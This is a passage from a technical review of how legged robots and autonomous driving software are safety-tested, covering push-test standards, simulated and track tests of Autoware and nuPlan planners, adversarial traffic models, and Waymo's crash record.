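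A standard push test has been under discussion since 2023, when ASTM International announced a proposed method for measuring whether a legged robot can walk through disturbances without falling (*Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots*). Bowen Weng, who led the impactor study, is one of its proponents. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* describes an IEEE study group's report calling for new tests of stability and of how robots behave when they fall.

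*China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a draft plan that includes methods for testing and grading what humanoids can do. In December 2026, China's industry ministry asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua, 2026).

| Standard | Robots covered | Stage | Balance tests |
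|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, June 2026 | None in ISO's public summary |
| Test methods for ISO 13482 | Service robots | Published | Slopes, steps, gaps, braking, acceleration |
| ASTM WK86916 | Legged robots | Proposed in 2023 | Resistance to disturbances |
| Chinese standard on mechanical safety | Humanoids | Planned, comments open in December 2026 | None announced yet |

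ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* would set common rules for industrial and service robots, including service robots used by people of any age or ability. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. A manufacturer that wants to put a humanoid into a crowd today can show that the robot copes with a slope or a step, but there is no agreed push strength for testing it or limit on how often it may fall.

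### A sketch of a realistic crowd test

This test is an illustration, not a published procedure. A simulated humanoid crosses a station hall many times among people who walk, stop, bump into it and occasionally lean on it, each about as often as people do in real life. Testers count how often the robot falls, hits someone with a limb, or falls on someone.

| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| Simulated robot with its real control software | Available for Digit, Cassie and the G1 |
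| Walkers who react to the robot | Available, but the recordings behind them contain no humanoids |
| Walkers with physical bodies | Available in NavIsaacLab, where support for humanoids is future work |
| How often people bump into the robot, lean on it or stop in front of it | Missing from all the push tests described here |
| Strength, direction and duration of each contact | An impactor can reproduce short blows, but the realistic mix is missing |
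| Injuries to people whom the robot hits or falls on | Missing from all the push tests described here |
| Agreed limit on falls and injuries | Missing |

A tester might start by modelling the walkers with a social force model adapted to legged robots, such as one from 2024 that Jafari and colleagues cite. The contact rates affect the result more, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Event | Times per hour | Chance that the robot falls | Falls per 1,000 hours |
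|---|---|---|---|
| Light brush | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Person ahead stops suddenly | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| Firm bump | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Collision with someone running | 0.01 | 3 in 10 | 3 |

The robot falls 5.2 times in 1,000 hours. More than half of those falls happen when people run into it, although that is the rarest event. If people ran into it three times as often, it would fall 11.2 times in 1,000 hours.

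The number of people hurt also depends on crowd density. A falling robot 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 0.85 m² of floor. In a crowd with one person per 2 m², it would hit somebody in about four falls out of ten if nobody stepped away. That is about two people hit per 1,000 hours.

Both middle columns are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a firm bump causes a fall no more than once in 1,000 times, a tester would need about 3,000 bumps without a fall. The Digit experiment had 36 hits, so testers would have to run most of the bumps in simulation and hit a real robot with an impactor to check that the simulated robot falls when the real one does.

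A tester would have to watch people to measure the frequencies. If collisions with someone running happened once per 100 hours, it would take 1,600 hours of observation to record 16 of them, enough to estimate their rate to within about 50%. That is far more footage than the public recordings contain. Footage of pedestrians bumping into each other could give a first estimate. That estimate might be too high, because people in Lausanne and Austin left more room around robots than around other people, or too low, if children run up to a humanoid to touch it.

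## What do realistic and aggressive tests find in the same vehicle?

Comparing aggressive and realistic tests of humanoids will require better data on crowds, but driving software has already undergone both. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source system that drove the Lincoln in the earlier track trials. Their Driver Licensing Test stages one conflict at a time. Their Driving Intelligence Test sends the car on laps through realistic traffic, but makes dangerous events more frequent and weights the crashes to compensate.

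Most of the testing took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, with a 30 mph speed limit and good weather. The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the results show how well it makes decisions but not how well it detects its surroundings.

### Fourteen staged conflicts

The 14 situations in the licensing test represent 71.5% of crashes on local urban roads. Each situation has between 33 and 84 cases, which range from easy to barely avoidable by the standard of recorded human braking. Autoware passed six situations and failed eight. (The paper's introduction gives eight passes, but its abstract and its table of results both give six.)

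| Situation | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 51 | 51 |
| Person crosses away from a marked crossing | 33 | 26 |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Another car turns right as Autoware goes straight | 72 | 39 |
| Another car turns left as Autoware goes straight | 57 | 21 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Autoware turns right as another car goes straight | 37 | 11 |
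| Car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 7 |
| The six situations it passed | 307 | 0 |

Autoware passed six tests: following another car, turning left, entering a roundabout, stopping for a person at a marked crossing, avoiding a vehicle stopped in the road and obeying a traffic light. Autoware could pass a test without driving well. At the marked crossing, it took 1.31 seconds on average to react to the person, slower than three-quarters of human drivers.

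Many of the failures were avoidable. In one case, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 m ahead, which counts as low risk in the test. Autoware braked only when it was very close to the pedestrian, and never harder than 2.5 m/s². In another, avoiding a left-turning car required braking at more than 4.3 m/s². Autoware began braking within a second but reached only 3 m/s². Engineers can reproduce both cases and work on the braking.

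Liu and colleagues call the other road users in the high-risk cases adversarial, but those road users hold a constant speed and don't react to the tested car. Only their starting positions and speeds make the cases hard. This keeps the test simple enough to repeat on a track, but it leaves out drivers who wait for the worst moment, like the cut-in policy that caught cars the learned attacker had missed.

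### 3,500 laps in traffic

For the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with signalised junctions, roundabouts and a main road. Each lap ended when the car crashed or completed the route. To save time, the simulator multiplied the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere.

After weighting, the estimate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have one reported crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times theirs. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the simulator records bumps at under 5 mph that people may never report to the police. Even if people had ten unreported crashes for every reported one, Autoware would crash about 90 times as often as they do.

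The laps also revealed three faults:

- *Getting stuck at a roundabout.* When another car edged slightly into Autoware's path as it entered a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance. This triggered a software error, and the car stayed where it was. It happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other.
- *Insisting on priority.* Autoware did not slow for drivers who were clearly about to enter a roundabout without giving way. It reacted only once they were in its path, which led to several crashes.
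- *Stopping at a green light.* Autoware stopped halfway through a left turn and blocked the junction. Its prediction software ignores traffic lights, so it expected a car facing a red light to drive straight through.

Autoware had passed all 40 traffic-light cases and all 53 left-turn cases in the licensing test. The third fault appeared only when a left turn, a green light and a car approaching a red light coincided, and none of the staged conflicts combined all three. The priority fault was less new, since Autoware had already hit cars entering the roundabout in 55 of 74 staged cases. Autoware's manual also lists the traffic-light problem as a known limitation. The roundabout error is therefore the clearest example of a fault that only the traffic test could find. Liu and colleagues reported it, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

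Two of the three faults left the car stationary without a collision. Liu and colleagues' crash estimate excludes laps on which the car got stuck, so it does not reflect how often Autoware blocked the road. If a car froze at the first roundabout on every lap, there would be no laps left from which to estimate a crash rate. Testers using this method should report the share of excluded laps next to the crash rate.

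### The same planners in different traffic

The Michigan tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the other drivers' behaviour matters. Studies of *planners*, the parts of driving software that choose the car's path, isolate this effect better because they keep the planner and the starting scene the same and change only the model that moves the other cars.

Most of these studies use nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded scenes. A planner gets up to 100 points per scene for progress, comfort and time to collision, and zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road. The standard reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that these cars don't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes and brake too hard when one merges. An aggressive planner can exploit this behaviour.

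*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven planners in traffic driven by a learned model, then made up to two cars per scene drive aggressively. The same model drives the aggressive cars, which keeps their movements fairly realistic. The table shows how six of the planners scored on a set of hard scenes, along with their scores in rule-based traffic. The first column of scores comes from a different scoring set-up, so comparing the order within each column is safer than comparing numbers across columns.

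| Planner | Type | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic | Learned traffic with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM-Planner | Learned, trained with attackers | 78.5 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Plan-R1 | Learned | 77.2 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 75.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68.2–69.2 | 70.8 | 68.1 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 61.6 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 59.7 | 76.6 | 73.6 |

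In this experiment, switching the ordinary traffic from rule-based to learned moves PLUTO from last to second and PDM-Closed from third to last. Adding attackers lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking.

These attackers were mild, though. Averaged over the seven planners, the collision part of the score fell from 87.7 to 87.4, and PDM-Closed and PlanTF scored slightly higher on it than before. Most of the drop in the overall score came from slower progress and shorter times to collision. The attackers mainly obstructed the planners, so the stable ranking may not hold for attackers that cause more crashes.

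*nuPlan-R* found a similar reversal with a different traffic model. On hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF's rose from 60.3 to 73.4. But the order depends on the measure. PDM-Closed avoided severe failures slightly more often, in 80.9% of scenes compared with 79.4% for PlanTF, a difference of about four scenes. PlanTF's advantage came from driving acceptably in every respect in 67% of scenes, compared with 47% for PDM-Closed.

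In the same study, the human driver's original path scored 68.8 in rule-based traffic and 85.9 in learned traffic, which suggests that the rule-based cars caused problems that the real drivers had not. The comparison somewhat favours learned traffic, because only the cars that interact most with the tested car use learned behaviour. The rest replay their recorded paths, which suits a tested car that is also replaying its own.

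Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with SMART controlling the other cars, and their results were less favourable to learned planners. Nearly all scores fell, though many planners improved in lane changes and turns. Planners trained in simulation, where their actions affect what happens next, did best. In lane-change scenes hand-edited to be extremely difficult, the learned planners' performance dropped abruptly, while the rule-based planners maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

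Two details of the set-up limit what can be concluded from these scores. The hard scenes were those on which PDM-Closed had scored worst in a larger sample, which biases the comparison against that planner. Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART choose its most probable movement every time, so that runs would be repeatable. This removes the unusual behaviour that a naturalistic policy is supposed to include, so the scores can't be used to estimate a failure rate on real roads.

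Part of the shift in scores may come from the scoring rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of nuPlan's rules compare the car with the recorded human path. As the other cars become more reactive, that path becomes harder to follow, and a planner can lose points for driving well but differently from the human. Testers can at least show how much scores depend on the traffic by reporting results for several kinds, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replay, rule-based cars and SMART.

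Harsher attacks can reveal differences between planners that perform similarly in ordinary tests. Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner score within about two points of each other on nuPlan's hard scenes in rule-based traffic. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested both in 64 scenes from another dataset in which the car in front brakes. With the default attack, Flow Planner failed in 13% of scenes and Diffusion Planner in 8%, which gives little reason to prefer either. Changing one constant in the attack's definition raised the failure rates to 42% and 11%.

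### Real cars, virtual traffic and remote-controlled targets

Liu and colleagues also took both tests to the physical Mcity track. They ran part of the licensing test on a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5. A dummy car and a dummy child stood on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. Unlike Autoware in the simulator, the Tesla had to detect them with its own sensors. It drove at 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five with the car turning left across its path and five with the child crossing the road outside a marked crosswalk.

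Autoware had collided in 47 of 90 simulated cases of those two situations, so the Tesla probably handles them better. But after ten passes, the Tesla's failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and it faced only two of the 14 situations.

For the traffic test, Autoware drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars. Liu and colleagues saw several kinds of crash, as in the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but hit it. The Lincoln had priority, but they think a more cautious car could have avoided the crash. They ran too few laps to check whether the real car crashes as often as the simulated one.

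*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system of this kind at Tongji University in Shanghai. It can combine real cars, mannequins, foam-covered driverless cars and simulated traffic in one scene, and a person in a driving simulator can control one of the other cars. In its adversarial mode, the background cars become more aggressive when the tested car copes well. This raised the frequency of moments with a time to collision below 2.5 seconds from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one run, another car sped up as the tested car merged. The tested car left too little room, and the two sideswiped each other.

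Another run shows the value of testing with real cars. Three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction under a cooperative driving program that had worked well in simulation. On the track, one car braked more gently than its simulated version had, and another then stopped suddenly in the middle of the junction. All six got through, but the program had relied on harder braking than the real car delivered.

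The Tongji system can also check whether a safety driver was right to take over, by continuing the scene in simulation with the driving software still in control. In one left turn, the safety driver had braked to let an oncoming car pass. In the simulation, the software turned first without trouble because the oncoming car slowed down. This result depends on how accurately the simulation models the oncoming driver. If the real driver would not have slowed down, taking over might have prevented a crash.

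Cui and colleagues checked the platform's realism by comparing it with five kinds of scene in which every car was real. The tested car drove itself, and people drove the others. The movements matched closely, with correlations of 0.985 to 0.993, but the team had first stretched and compressed the recordings in time to line them up. This hides some differences in timing, and a half-second difference can determine whether two cars collide. The cars' movements also fluctuated more on the platform than in reality, which the team attributes mainly to communication delays and simplified models of the background cars.

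Another Tongji team, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), replaced the virtual opponent with a real car in *Real-world Troublemaker*. The driverless target car receives its path over a 5G network and changes speed in response to the tested car. The team tried it on a car turning left across the target's path, and measured the time between one car passing the point where the two cars' paths cross and the other reaching it. The target is designed to make this interval dangerously short while driving smoothly and keeping to its lane.

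With the usual method, the target drives straight on at 3 m/s regardless of what the tested car does. The car brakes early, which removes the conflict. The smallest interval therefore missed the intended value by 2.1 seconds on average. The reacting target reduced this error to 0.73 seconds, over at least 30 runs with each method. That error is still large, given that the team counts any interval below 2.3 seconds as a severe conflict.

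Zhang and colleagues then drew 20 test conditions from records of real left turns and 20 from a distribution that makes short intervals more likely. Severe conflicts occurred in 20% of the realistic runs and 90% of the others. This is too few runs to estimate a useful crash rate, even with weighting. The target's intended speed of 11 km/h is also low for a city street.

In one run, the tested car turned first and left the target so little time that it had to brake. A test that checks only for collisions would have counted this as a pass, but if a person had been driving the target and had reacted late, the tested car might have caused a crash. A target that can't brake would have collided with the car, and a tester might have blamed the target. With a target that reacts, engineers can see that the car turned when it should have waited.

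### Do test results match what happens on the road?

Checking a test against reality requires a vehicle with both published test results and a long record on public roads, and Waymo's comes closest. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At the Michigan rate, human drivers would have about 810 reported crashes over that distance, so the record provides plenty of data on common kinds of crash.

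In the Chandler simulations, the Waymo car prevented 89% of the potentially avoidable crashes it faced as the responding driver. The similarity to 82% is encouraging but proves little, because the 89% covers fatal crashes in one city with the car in one role, while the 82% covers injury crashes of all kinds across the places where Waymo drives. Waymo also produced both figures. A stronger check would be for the company to publish a predicted rate for each type of crash before it opens in a new city, and for someone else to count the crashes afterwards.

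A fleet with a good crash record can still have serious failures. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

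Ordinary background drivers would not provoke the freeway failures, however many miles the car drove among them, because they follow lanes and change speed but don't close a road or hold back traffic on purpose. An attacker trained to cause collisions would not provoke them either, since it learns to steer and brake near the tested car. Passing a slow vehicle is often sensible, but it is dangerous when that vehicle is a patrol car blocking the road. To find this kind of mistake, a tester has to put cones, closed lanes and police into the scene, and count entering a closed road as a failure even if the car hits nothing.

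In Autoware's blocked roundabout, as in the previous case, the car did something it should not have done, but this did not affect the crash rate.

### What a pass and a failure support

Li and colleagues describe two ways a test can mislead. A good car can fail because no car could survive the situation, or a bad car can pass because the test is too easy. In their example of a test that is too easy, a car reaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. It passes, but the tester can't tell whether it was driving carefully or would have gone through anyway. The table accounts for both errors and includes humanoid push tests, which have no realistic counterpart yet.

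| Kind of test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged conflicts, such as the licensing test | The car can handle these conflicts from these starting states | The car lacks a basic skill, if a careful driver would have avoided the collision | How often such conflicts arise, or how the car does against drivers who react |
| Replayed traffic | The car drives safely while it stays near the recorded path | A possible fault, once engineers rule out cars that hit it because they couldn't react | How other drivers would respond to the car |
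| Realistic traffic with weighted rare events | The crash rate in the modelled traffic is below a stated limit | The crash rate is too high, and these events contribute to it | Dangers missing from the traffic model, and faults that cause no crash unless the tester counts them |
| Trained attackers | This attacker found no way to make the car fail | A specific weakness, if the collision was avoidable | The crash rate on real roads, or safety against every milder driver |
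| Real car with virtual or remote-controlled opponents | The car's real brakes and steering are good enough in these scenes | A fault that simulation may have hidden, or a delay in the test equipment | The crash rate in ordinary use, or the car's ability to detect others if it receives their positions by radio |
| Driving on public roads | Common crashes are rare in the places and conditions driven so far | A real danger within the current operational domain | The rate of very rare crashes, or safety in new places and with new software |
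| Pushes on a humanoid | The robot withstands pushes like these | A weakness in its balance | How often it would fall in a real crowd, or whom it would hurt |
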